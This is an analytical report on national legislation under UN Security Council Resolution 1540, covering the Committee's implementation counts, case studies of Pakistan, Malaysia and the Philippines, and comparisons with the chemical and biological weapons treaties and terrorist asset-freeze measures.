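- Between 70 and 73 states put technology as well as goods on their control lists.
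- Sixty states had some kind of catch-all rule, which lets officials stop an unlisted item if it may be meant for a weapon.
- No more than 41 states controlled the transport services that carry such goods.

Across all the fields for paragraphs 2 and 3, the average state had 93 recorded measures in 2008 (about 30%) and 128 in 2011 (about 41%), out of 313 that the Committee then counted, and 159 out of 332 in 2016 (about 48%). The distribution was very uneven. In 2016, seventeen states had more than 300 measures, while 110 had 150 or fewer, which is less than half of those possible.

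Regions also differed widely. In 2016 the UN's Western European and other group had 85% of possible measures in place, Eastern Europe 80%, Asia-Pacific 41%, Latin America and the Caribbean 39% and Africa 28%. Africa and Eastern Europe had each gained ten percentage points since 2011. States evidently adopt criminal offences more readily than licensing systems. On the prohibitions alone, Latin America and the Caribbean reached 74% and Africa 48%. The gap between regions was widest on border and export controls, where the Western group had 90% and Africa 18%.

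### What the counts leave out

The 1540 Committee warns that an X in its matrices does not mean a state has fully met its obligation, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. But the Committee still uses them in its reports to measure progress, and they are the best record available for all 193 members, so it matters in which direction they are likely to be wrong.

Some entries probably overstate what a state has put into law. Many criminal codes punish work on these weapons only if the person has a terrorist purpose, a condition that the resolution does not set. A dealer who smuggles a nerve agent ingredient for profit might escape such a law. In 2006 the Committee also found that some states relied on licensing rules for peaceful uses, reasoning that nobody would get a licence to make a weapon. Breaking the terms of a licence usually brought an administrative penalty,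 which is a weak deterrent to somebody who wants to build a weapon.

The word "enforcement" can also mislead, because for the prohibitions the Committee treats a provision that penalises an act as an enforcement measure. A state can be credited with enforcement on the day its penal code is published in the official gazette, before police or prosecutors have used it. The counts therefore don't measure how many states would catch a trafficker.

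Other entries understate what states have put into law. A blank field means that the experts lacked information, so a government that publishes few of its laws, or never answers the Committee, may have relevant laws that its entry omits. These missing laws are hard to count, and the Committee does not estimate how many there are.

The most serious problem in measuring delay is dating the laws. A matrix entry shows that a law existed when the experts recorded it, but the law may already have been decades old. The 1540 Committee acknowledged in 2016 that some newly recorded measures came from laws that states had passed before 2010 and that earlier matrices had missed. The recorded number of states with a law on accounting for biological materials in production and use fell from at least 61 in 2011 to 52 in 2016. The Committee attributed the lower biological figures mainly to a stricter reading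 of the laws, so the fall does not show that any state repealed one.

Changes to the form have a similar effect. The Committee approved new templates in 2013 and 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields. Removing a field that most states had left blank raises the share of recorded measures even if no state has passed a new law, and removing one that most had filled lowers it. The 2017 revision came between the 2016 and 2022 figures, so the drop from 42% to 40% for securing materials may reflect the new form, as may some of the gains elsewhere in the table.

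100% is the wrong target for many states. The 2016 review's total of 64,076 possible measures is 332 fields multiplied by 193 members, so the Committee counted every field as possible for every state. Yet one of the UN's regional groups had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. In 2006 the Committee insisted that states without sensitive materials must still legislate, because traffickers could pass through their territory. Ten years later it still held that the duties on borders and exports were the same for everyone, but thought its reviews could take more account of what a state is able to make and export. Both positions are reasonable, because a small island state may well need a law on trans-shipment but has little use for detailed rules on storing plutonium.

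### How long the remaining laws might take

The Committee reported that recorded measures grew by about 6% between 2016 and 2022. The weakest area was securing materials, where 40% of possible measures were on record in 2022. One can apply the 6% growth rate to this area, but the result depends on how the Committee calculated it.

If the 6% rise over six years means six percentage points, the share grows by one point a year, and the remaining 60 points would take 60 years, until about 2082. If it means relative growth, the share multiplies by 1.06 every six years, from 40% to 42.4%, then to 44.9%. To reach 100%, it would have to grow by a factor of 2.5, which takes 15.7 six-year periods, or about 94 years.

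The first reading seems more likely. When the Committee reported an increase of 7% in 2016, it meant percentage points, since the share had gone from 41% to 48%. The 2022 figures for paragraphs 2 and 3, weighted by the number of fields each had in 2016, also come to about 54%, six points above 48%. The figures by weapon type do not quite fit, since they rose by eight to ten points, but the new template may explain the difference.

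The calculation illustrates the pace and is not a forecast. The 6% is a rate for all measures together, and the areas moved very differently. Prohibitions gained eleven points in those six years and would be complete in the mid-2030s if they continued at that speed. The share for securing materials fell by two points, a trend that would never lead to completion, although it had gained about a point a year between 2011 and 2016. In that earlier period, states that started with low scores gained about twelve points on average and those with high scores about four, which suggests that states adopt the last measures more slowly than the first.

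Not all the missing fields need filling, because some do not apply to a given state. If 70% were enough, the fields on securing materials would still take 30 years from 2022 to reach that level at one percentage point a year, on top of the 18 years that had already passed.

A new count is due with the Committee's next comprehensive review, which the Council wants before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). In December 2025, the Committee settled how it will carry out the review, according to What's In Blue. In the meantime, the Committee periodically updates the matrices and sends them to governments for comment. The number of states that had sent it a voluntary action plan, setting out what they intend to do, rose from 35 in March 2022 to 39 by November 2025.

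## Why did some states legislate within months and others after a decade?

Pakistan had a new export control law 148 days after the Council adopted Resolution 1540. India passed its law in 2005, Malaysia in 2010, the Philippines in 2015 and Thailand in 2019. The resolution imposed the same duty on all five on the same day, so something else must explain the gap of almost fifteen years between the first law and the last.

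Pakistan and Malaysia, the two best-documented cases, both passed their laws when a foreign partner was pressing them to legislate and they wanted something from that partner. A shortage of expert staff seems to matter more after a law passes, when officials have to write detailed rules and start issuing licences. But all five countries eventually legislated, so they are a poor guide to the states that still have not.

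### Pakistan

Pakistan already had export rules before 2004, but they were poor. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* lists four sets from 1998 to 2000. The first banned all exports of nuclear material, while later ones explained how to get a licence to export enriched uranium. Agencies under the defence ministry were automatically exempt, and a trade official could waive the rules for any firm. Pakistan also had an ordinance from 2000 that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention.

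Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run one of Pakistan's main nuclear laboratories, apparently did not need these loopholes, because hardly anyone in government supervised him. In February 2004 he confessed to passing nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea and other countries. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and the foreign ministry prepared a law to answer the concerns of the IAEA and the United States. The government introduced the bill on 7 June, 40 days after the Council's vote. Both houses passed it in September, and it took effect when the president signed it on 23 September.

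The IAEA's *Export Control on Goods, Technologies, Material and Equipment* (2004) reproduces the whole Act. The Act provides for up to 14 years in prison and applies to Pakistanis abroad. Its preamble mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention and Pakistan's obligations "as a responsible nuclear weapon State", but not Resolution 1540. The Act covers only part of what the Council required. It regulates exports, transit and transshipment, but paragraph 2 of the resolution also calls for a ban on privately making a nuclear weapon, and the Act does not make this an offence inside Pakistan.

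The resolution probably had less to do with Pakistan's speed than the dates suggest. In January 2004, before Khan's confession, the United States and Pakistan had already agreed on an American aid package that included money for export and border controls. Japan gave Pakistan English translations of Japanese export regulations, and a senior American trade official discussed export controls in Islamabad in May. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, described the bill as an effort to calm concerns about Khan. The bill did not affect Khan because the government chose not to apply it to past conduct.

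Pakistan then took much longer to put the Act into practice. According to SECDIV, the foreign ministry division that issues the licences, the government published its first control lists in 2005, created the division in 2007 and issued full rules for licensing, investigation and prosecution only in 2009. It still updates the lists, most recently in January 2026 (The Express Tribune, *Govt revises export control regime*, 2026).

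### Malaysia and the Khan network

Khan first built his black-market channels to buy nuclear technology for Pakistan and later used them to sell it. Libya wanted gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, reports that the order was initially for 5,000 machines and later grew to 10,000.

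An order of that size required factories, and the network spread the work over several countries. Middlemen from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain took part. Workshops in Turkey assembled European parts into centrifuge motors and frequency converters, which control the motors' speed. Khan's closest aide, a Sri Lankan named Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, ran his side of the business from Malaysia. Lieggi and Sabatini write in *Malaysia's Export Control Law* that a Malaysian company called SCOPE made components for an advanced type of centrifuge and another firm in Malaysia supplied aluminium rotors for 200 simpler ones.

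The network's Malaysian business became public after authorities intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003. *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the containers carried the name of a Malaysian company.

Malaysia had no comprehensive controls on such exports at the time, but better controls might not have kept the network out. Salisbury argues that smugglers often choose a country as much for its level of development and their personal connections there as for its weak rules. He also notes, citing the Malaysian police, that very few people at SCOPE knew what the parts were for. The law Malaysia eventually passed relies on exporters to declare controlled goods themselves, according to MASSA's guide to the permit system, *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. A firm that doesn't recognise what it is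 making could therefore still ship it without a permit.

Malaysia passed no such law for six years after the resolution. It submitted its first report to the 1540 Committee, dated 26 October 2004, two days before the deadline. The government acknowledged in the report that its export laws were mainly "based on economic reasons", but said it needed no help carrying out the resolution. Lieggi and Sabatini found that governments across Southeast Asia distrusted the international export control groups and called Resolution 1540 an unfunded mandate.

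Smugglers used Malaysian ports more after Dubai tightened its controls under American pressure. From August 2008 to early 2010, American prosecutors brought or won at least six cases involving military technology shipped through Malaysia. But Salisbury cites a count of 122 cases of illicit Iranian purchasing, of which only five involved Malaysia, compared with 38 for China and 13 for the United Arab Emirates.

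Malaysia received foreign help well before it passed its law. American officials helped it draft regulations and plan a licensing system, Japan invited Malaysian officials to annual seminars, and the European Union supported drafting workshops from 2008. In February 2009 the American ambassador, James Keith, said publicly that Malaysia needed "the political will to give priority to this set of policies". Najib Razak became prime minister that year and wanted warmer relations with the United States. President Barack Obama had invited him to a Nuclear Security Summit on 12 and 13 April 2010, and governments were expected to bring commitments. Malaysia's lower house passed the Strategic Trade Bill on 5 April, a week before the summit.

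Parliament finished passing the Act on 6 May, and it came into force on 1 January 2011 with five sets of subsidiary legislation, according to Hamzah's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. MASSA dates enforcement from 1 April 2011. The trade ministry (MITI) says in *Strategic Trade Act 2010* that Resolution 1540 obliged Malaysia to set up export controls. That is a fair account of why the law exists, but the obligation was the same in 2005 as in 2010, so the summit and the new prime minister explain the timing much better.

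### The Philippines and the rest of Southeast Asia

The Philippines passed its Strategic Trade Management Act in 2015 and issued its first export authorisations in October 2020. Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac, who directs the licensing office, explained part of the delay in an interview in *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the UN research institute UNICRI's journal on the resolution. Officials spent two years drafting the implementing rules and almost another year getting them approved and published. They studied licensing in seven other jurisdictions, including Malaysia, and then had to adapt what they learned to Philippine law.

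The office still had trouble with enforcement in 2024. Other Philippine regulators can take a complaint straight to a prosecutor, but under the 2015 Act this office has to go through the police or another law enforcement agency first. It was preparing amendments to change this.

The table shows how long each country took to pass a law and then to put licensing into operation. The last stage is not the same for all three, because the available dates mark different events.

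| Country | Law passed | Time since Resolution 1540 | Licensing milestone | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | September 2004 | 5 months | Full licensing and enforcement rules, 2009 | About 5 years |
| Malaysia | May 2010 | 6 years | Act and five sets of rules in force, January 2011 | 8 months |
| Philippines | 2015 | About 11 years | First export authorisations, October 2020 | About 5 years |

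The date of a statute can be a poor guide to when a country's controls start to work. Pakistan passed its law more than five and a half years before Malaysia, but it had a full set of rules only one to two years before Malaysia did. That shorter gap slightly understates Pakistan's lead, because its prison terms applied from 2004 and its control lists from 2005.

Thailand's Act of 2019 came fifteen years after the resolution. Pacific Forum (2021), summarising a meeting of export control specialists, described Vietnam, Cambodia and Brunei as slower still. By June 2026, 22 years after the resolution, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN disarmament office. This count leaves out laws that cover other parts of the resolution, such as a ban on chemical weapons,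 which some of the other five may have.

### Scandal and outside pressure

The same scandal hit Pakistan and Malaysia in the same few months, but Malaysia did not legislate in 2004 or 2005, which suggests that public embarrassment was not enough to produce a law. Pakistan was in a worse position, however, because the man at the centre of the network had run a state laboratory, whereas Malaysia's government could treat the affair as the work of a foreign businessman and a few private firms.

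American pressure alone does not explain the timing either. Washington wanted better controls from Malaysia for years before it got them. The pressure seems to have worked once Najib wanted a closer relationship and had a deadline for showing results. Pakistan needed to reassure a government that was giving it aid. The governments that pressed Malaysia and Pakistan for these laws also helped write them, so one cannot separate the effect of pressure from that of assistance.

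This is the best-supported explanation of why Pakistan legislated in five months and Malaysia in six years, but it rests on only those two countries. It also leaves open how much the resolution added. American officials could tell Malaysia that it already had a legal duty, which may have made their request harder to refuse. But they might have made the same request without the resolution, as they had begun to do with Pakistan before it was adopted.

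### Trade and industry

Export controls impose costs on exporters, and Malaysia depended heavily on high-technology exports. Lieggi and Sabatini write that many Malaysian officials would remain reluctant to stop a shipment without clear proof that it was meant for a weapon. A port with loose rules can also gain business when its competitors tighten theirs, as happened in Malaysia after Dubai tightened its rules. Pacific Forum adds that Southeast Asian governments put economic growth first and fear that richer countries use these controls to deny them technology.

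But a large export industry can also be a reason to legislate. Sacedon-Dimayacyac says the Philippine controls have protected local firms from secondary sanctions, which are penalties that a country imposes on foreign companies for dealing with its adversaries. The value of strategic goods exported under the Philippine system rose from $3.6 million in the last three months of 2020 to $4.5 billion in 2021 and $14.4 billion in 2023. Real trade does not grow that fast, so the rise more likely reflects exporters gradually starting to apply for licences than an economic benefit of the controls, as she presents it.

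Industry affects how governments think about these laws, but it pushes them in both directions, so on its own it is a poor predictor of when a country will act.

### Older laws, drafters and parliamentary time

Existing laws can greatly shorten the work, and many states already had some in 2004. Pakistan could leave chemical weapons out of its new Act because it had legislated on them in 2000.

A broad law can be useful years after it passes, as Malaysia's was. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips without new legislation. The Exchange Asia's *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports* explains that the ministry used the catch-all clause in the 2010 Act while it considered adding the chips to its control list. Exporters now have to give 30 days' notice.

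Parliamentary time does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the documented cases. Pakistan's bill became law in 108 days, and Malaysia's parliament finished about a month after the lower house voted. Both governments wanted the bill and had help with drafting. The longer delay in Pakistan and the Philippines came when officials had to turn the law into working procedures. That work needs people who understand customs, criminal law and the technology. Malaysia reduced it by adopting the European Union's control list.

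Poorer countries may lack expertise even before drafting begins, when they have to work out which laws they need. In the Arms Control Association's *Nearly at the Brink*, the former Committee expert Richard Cupitt counts more than 200 separate obligations per state under the resolution and writes that a thorough assessment of just one country's export controls can cost over $100,000. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says that countries with less capacity struggle to decide what to legislate first, because the resolution overlaps with many treaties and other UN demands. Vietnam was still drafting its law in 2024, when American and European advisers held their seventh workshop on it.

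The Committee's regional counts fit this explanation, since Africa has far fewer recorded measures than Europe. But European states also had more laws before 2004, more industry to control and closer ties to the export control groups. A regional average can't separate the effects of these factors. That would require following many countries over time and recording each one's income, trade, older laws and foreign assistance before it legislated.

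### Vague wording and the missing deadline

States have long disagreed about which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical guide. UNODA reports that the Committee has now published its first, a voluntary guide on export controls. It appeared more than twenty years after the resolution, too late for any of the five countries here.

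The lack of guidance probably slowed the drafters. The Philippine officials had to look at seven other systems partly because the resolution does not specify what a licensing procedure should contain. But Pakistan wrote its Act under the same vague wording in a few months, and other countries' laws were available to copy. The vague wording may also have made it easier to claim compliance, because a government could call almost any customs law appropriate.

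Malaysia's experience suggests, though only weakly, that deadlines focus a government's attention. Malaysia submitted its report, which the Council had only requested, two days before the due date, but took another six years to pass the law, which the Council had required without setting a date. However, a report is far easier to produce than a law. The Nuclear Security Summit in Washington also served as a deadline, since Najib would have had little to show there if the bill had still been pending. It is conjecture whether a fixed deadline for legislation in Resolution 1540 would have brought the law forward, because no comparable group of states had one.

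There is even less evidence about the effect of penalties, because the Council never threatened any. The Committee avoids judging individual states, as Cupitt explains, so governments that did nothing risked little from it, although they might still face pressure from Washington. Threatening penalties might have led states to legislate faster, or to pass laws that nobody enforced.

### Resentment at being legislated for

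Pakistan and India were among the strongest critics of the Council's lawmaking, yet both legislated early, which suggests that resentment did not cause other governments' delays. Pakistan denied that the Council could legislate for the world, but passed its own law within five months of the resolution. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?", in a statement that the Stimson Center quotes, and legislated the following year.

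These two are unusual critics because both have nuclear weapons and good reason to present themselves as responsible owners. Resentment could have more effect on a government with less to gain. But the distrust that Pacific Forum describes in Southeast Asia is more about export controls than the Council's powers. Governments there remember being coerced with such controls, and many have a tradition of staying out of great-power blocs, so they might well have been just as slow under a treaty.

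Cupitt also observed in 2012 that states had rarely used formal opportunities to question the resolution's legitimacy since its adoption. Objections to the Council's role may have reduced goodwill toward the resolution, but none of the country timelines examined here shows that they delayed a law.

### Help from the Committee

The Committee matches governments that ask for help with countries and organisations that offer it. In August 2025 its chairman, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, reported 33 requests from 24 states, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025). Many more states have large gaps in their laws. Some governments may not know what to ask for, and others, like Malaysia in 2004, may prefer to say that they need nothing.

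The Committee's experts cannot easily fill this gap, because they have no mandate to approach a government that has not asked for them. They also can't tell a state which of its many obligations to deal with first. The Stimson Center concludes that states end up prioritizing what they already care about or can most easily get help with. So far, 157 governments have named an official as their point of contact for the resolution. But a 2020 survey that reached the officials of 105 states received only 34 replies, and many respondents were unsure what their role was.

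The Committee has also had too few people for most of its existence. Cupitt writes that it had eight experts in April 2011 and only two by mid-2012, just as the Council raised the number of posts to nine. Its direct budget was about $3.1 million in 2011. In March 2026 it had six experts, and What's In Blue reports that the Council had not yet agreed on a chairman for the year.

The pandemic stopped much of the Committee's ordinary work. The Committee held no training courses for national officials for four years, then ran two in 2024. Its open meetings with other UN members resumed in October 2024 after a three-year break.

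Political disputes then slowed the Committee's work again. The Committee is supposed to submit a work programme each January, but in August 2025 it was still negotiating that year's. A proposal passes only if no member objects, so a single government can stop an expert from travelling to a workshop. Britain complained in August 2025 of "unwarranted objections" to such trips. The United States accused Russia of blocking experts from events that had Western sponsors or covered sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. Russia replied that the Committee must stay strictly within its mandate and not become a means of interfering in states' internal affairs.

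The Committee took part in 17 outreach events in 2005, 54 in 2011 and 26 in 2025. Small governments could have fewer chances to learn what they have to do when there are fewer events. But the recent disputes can't explain the long delays that occurred before the pandemic. Malaysia passed its law in 2010 and the Philippines in 2015, when the Committee was more active in the field than it has been lately.

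The Committee's troubles also matter less where governments get help directly from other governments, as Pakistan and Malaysia did and other countries still do. The European Union's programme has offered assistance on export controls to 53 countries, often alongside an American programme. With support from both, Moldova recently passed a new export control law while the Committee's members were arguing over where its experts could go.

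## Are treaties or narrower Council mandates carried out any sooner?

Resolution 1540 set no deadline for national laws, but in October 2003 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave themselves two years to pass the laws their treaty requires. By the deadline, about a third of them had laws that covered all the main points.

States do not seem to pass laws under treaties much faster than they have under Resolution 1540, but they have carried out some narrower Council decisions sooner. Canada and Britain had regulations freezing terrorist funds within two weeks of Resolution 1373, because existing statutes let ministers act without a new law. Canada took longer to pass the criminal offences that the same resolution called for, and states are taking even longer to set up the airline passenger data systems that the Council required in 2017.

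### National laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII of the Convention requires each party to ban people and companies from doing what the treaty bans states from doing, and to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's permanent body in The Hague, tracks whether parties have done this. Since 2013 it has looked for a set of "initial measures", the minimum that even a country without a chemical industry needs. They include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on listed chemicals and a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW.

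At the end of July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had some implementing law and 130 (67%) had laws that covered all the initial measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Three years earlier, the figures were 158 and 122, according to the 2022 *Overview*. In 2025, 28 years after the treaty entered into force, 27 parties still had no law on record. All but two of them had told the OPCW that they had a draft, though some governments admitted that theirs had stalled for years.

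The OPCW relies on what governments report. If a government does not answer the yearly questionnaire, the OPCW generally leaves that government's old entry unchanged. Only nine of the 27 answered in 2025. Some governments told the OPCW that they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject.

The treaty's early years are a closer comparison with Resolution 1540, and on a simple measure, the share of states with laws and penalties, the two are about level. In October 2003, six and a half years after the Convention entered into force, 92 of its 154 parties (60%) had a law with the basic prohibitions and 86 (56%) had penalties, according to the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Thirteenth Session* (2008). Seven years after the vote on Resolution 1540, the 1540 Committee had recorded a law against making nuclear weapons in 115 of 192 states (60%) and penalties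 in 92 (48%).

Both figures have flaws. Many of the 154 parties joined after 1997, so they had less time, while the nuclear count includes laws that states passed long before 2004. The treaty's percentage also leaves out states that had not joined. Measured against all 191 UN members at the time, 92 states is about 48%, almost eleven years after the treaty opened for signature. Resolution 1540 comes out ahead on that measure, though partly because of the older laws.

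The OPCW and the 1540 Committee also report different totals for chemical weapons, although they should be counting much the same laws. For 2008, the OPCW lists 123 parties with prohibitions and 121 with penalties. The 1540 Committee, whose experts record what they can find in the texts of national laws, counted 105 states with a law against making chemical weapons and 96 with a penalty. Because the two counts differ by 18 and 25 states on the same subject in the same year, a difference of a few percentage points between a treaty and a resolution means very little.

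### A deadline for national laws

The Convention's first review conference, held in The Hague in May 2003, called for two action plans, one to bring more states into the treaty and one to get national laws passed (Spence 2005, *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*). In October the members adopted the second, the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), which called it "imperative" that every party that had not yet passed the required laws do so by the members' meeting in November 2005. Governments were to set interim dates and to say, preferably by March 2004, what help they needed or could give. The OPCW's staff would report regularly on progress, and in November 2005 the members would decide whether further measures were necessary.

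Resolution 1540 has no deadline, and the plan is the nearest thing to a test of what effect one would have. The table shows how many parties had laws covering all the "key areas", an older standard that the OPCW replaced in 2013.

| Count | Parties to the treaty | Laws covering all key areas | Added since previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 145 | 39 (27%) | |
| October 2003 (plan adopted) | 154 | 51 (33%) | 12 |
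| November 2004 | 166 | 52 (31%) | 1 |
| October 2005 (deadline due) | 174 | 59 (34%) | 7 |
| 2006 | 181 | 72 (40%) | 13 |
| 2007 | 182 | 77 (42%) | 5 |
| September 2008 | 184 | 82 (45%) | 5 |

Only eight more parties had complete laws at the deadline than when the plan began. The percentage hardly moved, partly because twenty states joined the treaty in those two years, and new members often have no law ready. The new members explain only some of the failure, because even if none of them had complete laws, the share among the 154 older members would have reached just 38%.

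The plan did get governments to draft laws. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), the number of draft laws that its staff had proposed or commented on rose from 36 in October 2003 to 152, from 92 governments, two years later. The staff also made 65 assistance visits under the plan, 41 of them in 2005. Thirteen more parties had complete laws by the next count, the largest gain in the table, so two years may have been too short for a country that started from nothing.

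Resolution 1540 makes this a poor test, because the Council adopted it six months into the plan and used it to demand many of the same chemical weapons laws from the same governments. A parliament that passed such a law in 2006 could have been responding to either or both.

The OPCW attributes the delays to causes similar to those in Southeast Asia. Officials first had to persuade other ministries that the subject mattered. Some countries had no experienced drafters, or none with time to spare. Elections and changes of government meant that work on bills had to start again, and bills that reached parliament had to compete for time there.

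Governments that missed the deadline suffered no penalty. In November 2007 the members urged those without complete laws to report what steps they were taking, if possible before March 2008, and 42 of 105 did so in time. Between 2013 and 2025 the number of parties with all the initial measures rose steadily from 107 to 130, or about two a year.

By 2006, 95% of parties had named a National Authority, a simpler duty in the same article, compared with 40% that had complete laws. Today Somalia is the only party that has not named one. A government needs parliament to create a crime but can usually name an office by administrative order.

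### Counting from the day a treaty binds

When a government legislates before it ratifies a treaty, the delay comes before the treaty binds it. Few governments start drafting a law while the Council is still negotiating a resolution, so nearly all of the delay comes after the resolution binds them. Measuring from the binding date therefore counts nearly all of the delay under a resolution but only part of the delay under a treaty.

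Four countries show how much the starting point matters under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The dates of the Albanian and Andorran laws come from the OPCW's *Legislation Compendium*.

| Country | National law | Time since the treaty opened for signature | Time since the treaty bound the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 1996 | 3 years 3 months | None (law came a year earlier) |
| United States | October 1998 | 5 years 9 months | 1 year 6 months |
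| Albania | July 2003 | 10 years 6 months | 6 years 2 months |
| Andorra | February 2005 | 12 years 1 month | 1 year 11 months |

Andorra was the last of the four to pass its law, but it looks three times as fast as Albania when measured from the date the treaty became binding on each country, because Andorra joined only in 2003. By the same measure, Britain seems to have had no delay, although it needed more than three years to pass its law. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the United States signed in January 1993. It ratified only days before the treaty took effect and passed its implementing law the following year.

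It is hard to establish how many states legislated before ratifying, as Britain did. By December 1997, eight months after the treaty took effect, only 24 of 103 parties had told the OPCW of any national measures, though others may have had laws they had not yet reported. The figure still suggests that a large part of the early membership ratified first and legislated later, much as states had to legislate after Resolution 1540 bound them. The bias therefore affects careful governments like Britain's but is probably modest for the membership as a whole.

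### New chemicals on the treaty's list

The Convention has one procedure that works rather like a Council decision. Its members can change the annex that lists controlled chemicals, and the change binds every party 180 days after formal notice, without new ratification. On 27 November 2019, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, they used this procedure to add the Novichok family of nerve agents and some related chemicals to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled part of the list. The new entries bound all 193 parties from 7 June 2020, just over six months later.

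Five years after that, the OPCW could confirm that 82 parties, or 43%, had written the change into national law. Another 12 were still doing so. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW, so the true figure may be higher. The regional pattern resembles the one for Resolution 1540, with the change confirmed in 21 of 29 parties in the Western group and 13 of 52 in Africa.

Some of the 82 countries did not have to do anything because their laws refer directly to the treaty's list. The new chemicals became controlled under national law as soon as the treaty changed. Countries that had copied the list into a statute, a regulation or a national control list generally had to amend the copy, although both groups had the same duty from the same day.

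### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and vaguer. Its Article IV, reproduced in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of these weapons on its territory. It sets no date and does not mention criminal penalties. CBW Events, which publishes reports from the treaty's meetings, describes this obligation as a duty to enforce on oneself a promise not to do something. The treaty has no counterpart to the OPCW and, according to NTI, a Washington research group, no formal system for checking compliance.

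National implementation was poor for a long time. Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, observed that 23 years after the treaty took effect, some parties had passed laws and others had not. They thought the Aum Shinrikyo sect's 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo had shown why criminal laws were needed. In 2008, 33 years after the treaty took effect, the 1540 Committee could find a law against making biological weapons in only 86 of the UN's 192 members.

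Eight years later the Committee counted 129 states with one, 43 more than before. That gain is the best sign that the Council added something to a treaty that many governments had neglected. The Committee acknowledges that some of the gain may come from experts finding older laws. But de Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, assessed the national laws directly and also found a clear increase in criminal legislation over the 18 years after Resolution 1540. He describes the increase as coinciding with the resolution, and the evidence supports little more than that. The letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States in 2001 had given governments another reason to act.

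National laws on biological weapons still lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical weapons in the Committee's 2022 figures, although 184 states belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention by then. Daniel Feakes, head of the treaty's small support unit, drew attention to the gap in *Remarks by Daniel Feakes* (2022). Researchers had no central place to look up the laws until 2023, when the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London group VERTIC opened a database. UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation* (2024) announces a discussion of the trends a year after the database opened.

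### Freezing assets

When the Council orders states to freeze the funds of named people, a government has very little to work out. It needs to give its banks the names and have a law that makes them obey. In Resolution 1267 of 15 October 1999, the Council gave states thirty days before they had to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. The freeze was to begin on 14 November unless the Taliban handed over Osama bin Laden.

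Some countries can meet such a date because they have an enabling statute, a law that lets the government carry out Council decisions by regulation. Britain's is the United Nations Act of 1946. When the Council decides on measures under Article 41 of the Charter, the Act lets ministers issue an order that can create offences and penalties and takes effect before parliament has debated it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have similar acts from the same period.

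These acts proved useful after the Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001. The resolution required states to freeze "without delay" the funds of people who commit terrorist acts, but left states to decide who those people were. Canada issued its regulations four days later, on 2 October, and Britain's order came into force after twelve days, on 10 October. Both governments also used the acts to make it an offence to supply such people with money.

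Canada also needed an ordinary statute for the wider criminal offences in the same resolution. The government hurried that bill through parliament, and it became law on 18 December, after 81 days. This is an unusually good comparison because the government, the resolution and the sense of emergency were the same in both cases. Legislation took about twenty times as long as regulation, although the statute was also a much bigger piece of work.

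Rules made this quickly can fail later in court. In January 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down the order that then gave effect to Resolution 1373. The judges held that the general wording of the 1946 Act did not allow ministers to restrict basic rights so severely without clear authority from Parliament. Parliament passed a temporary law two weeks later to keep the freezes in place, and a permanent one by the end of the year. It took more than eight years for the rules to get the debate that an ordinary bill would have had at the start.

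Britain and Canada are also poor guides to the rest of the world. The Council asked every state to report by April 2003 on how it was applying the sanctions on al-Qaida and the Taliban, including the asset freeze. That autumn its monitors found that 108 of 191 UN members had not reported. Some of those governments had surely frozen accounts without saying so, but without their reports there is no reliable count of how many states acted within days, or at all.

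### Terrorism offences and the Financing Convention

Resolution 1373 also required states to make terrorist acts and the financing of terrorism serious crimes in their own law. The wording of this requirement is much like that of Resolution 1540. The Council did not define terrorism or set a deadline for the laws, though it gave states 90 days to send a first report. Yet every UN member had sent a report by the end of 2003, while eight have still not sent one under Resolution 1540.

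More countries also passed the main law. A 2015 Financial Action Task Force review found that almost all of the nearly 200 jurisdictions it examined had made financing terrorism a crime, but only about one in six had ever convicted anyone of it.

The Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, is a likely reason for the high number of laws. In October 2001 it added the main financial demands of Resolution 1373 to those standards and asked its members to comply by June 2002. It and its regional partners send assessors to a country, publish a rating for each standard and name the countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere treat business with a named country as risky, which gives its finance ministry a reason unrelated to the Council to get the law passed. The 1540 Committee publishes its matrices but avoids judging any state, and a blank field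 has no consequences for the government.

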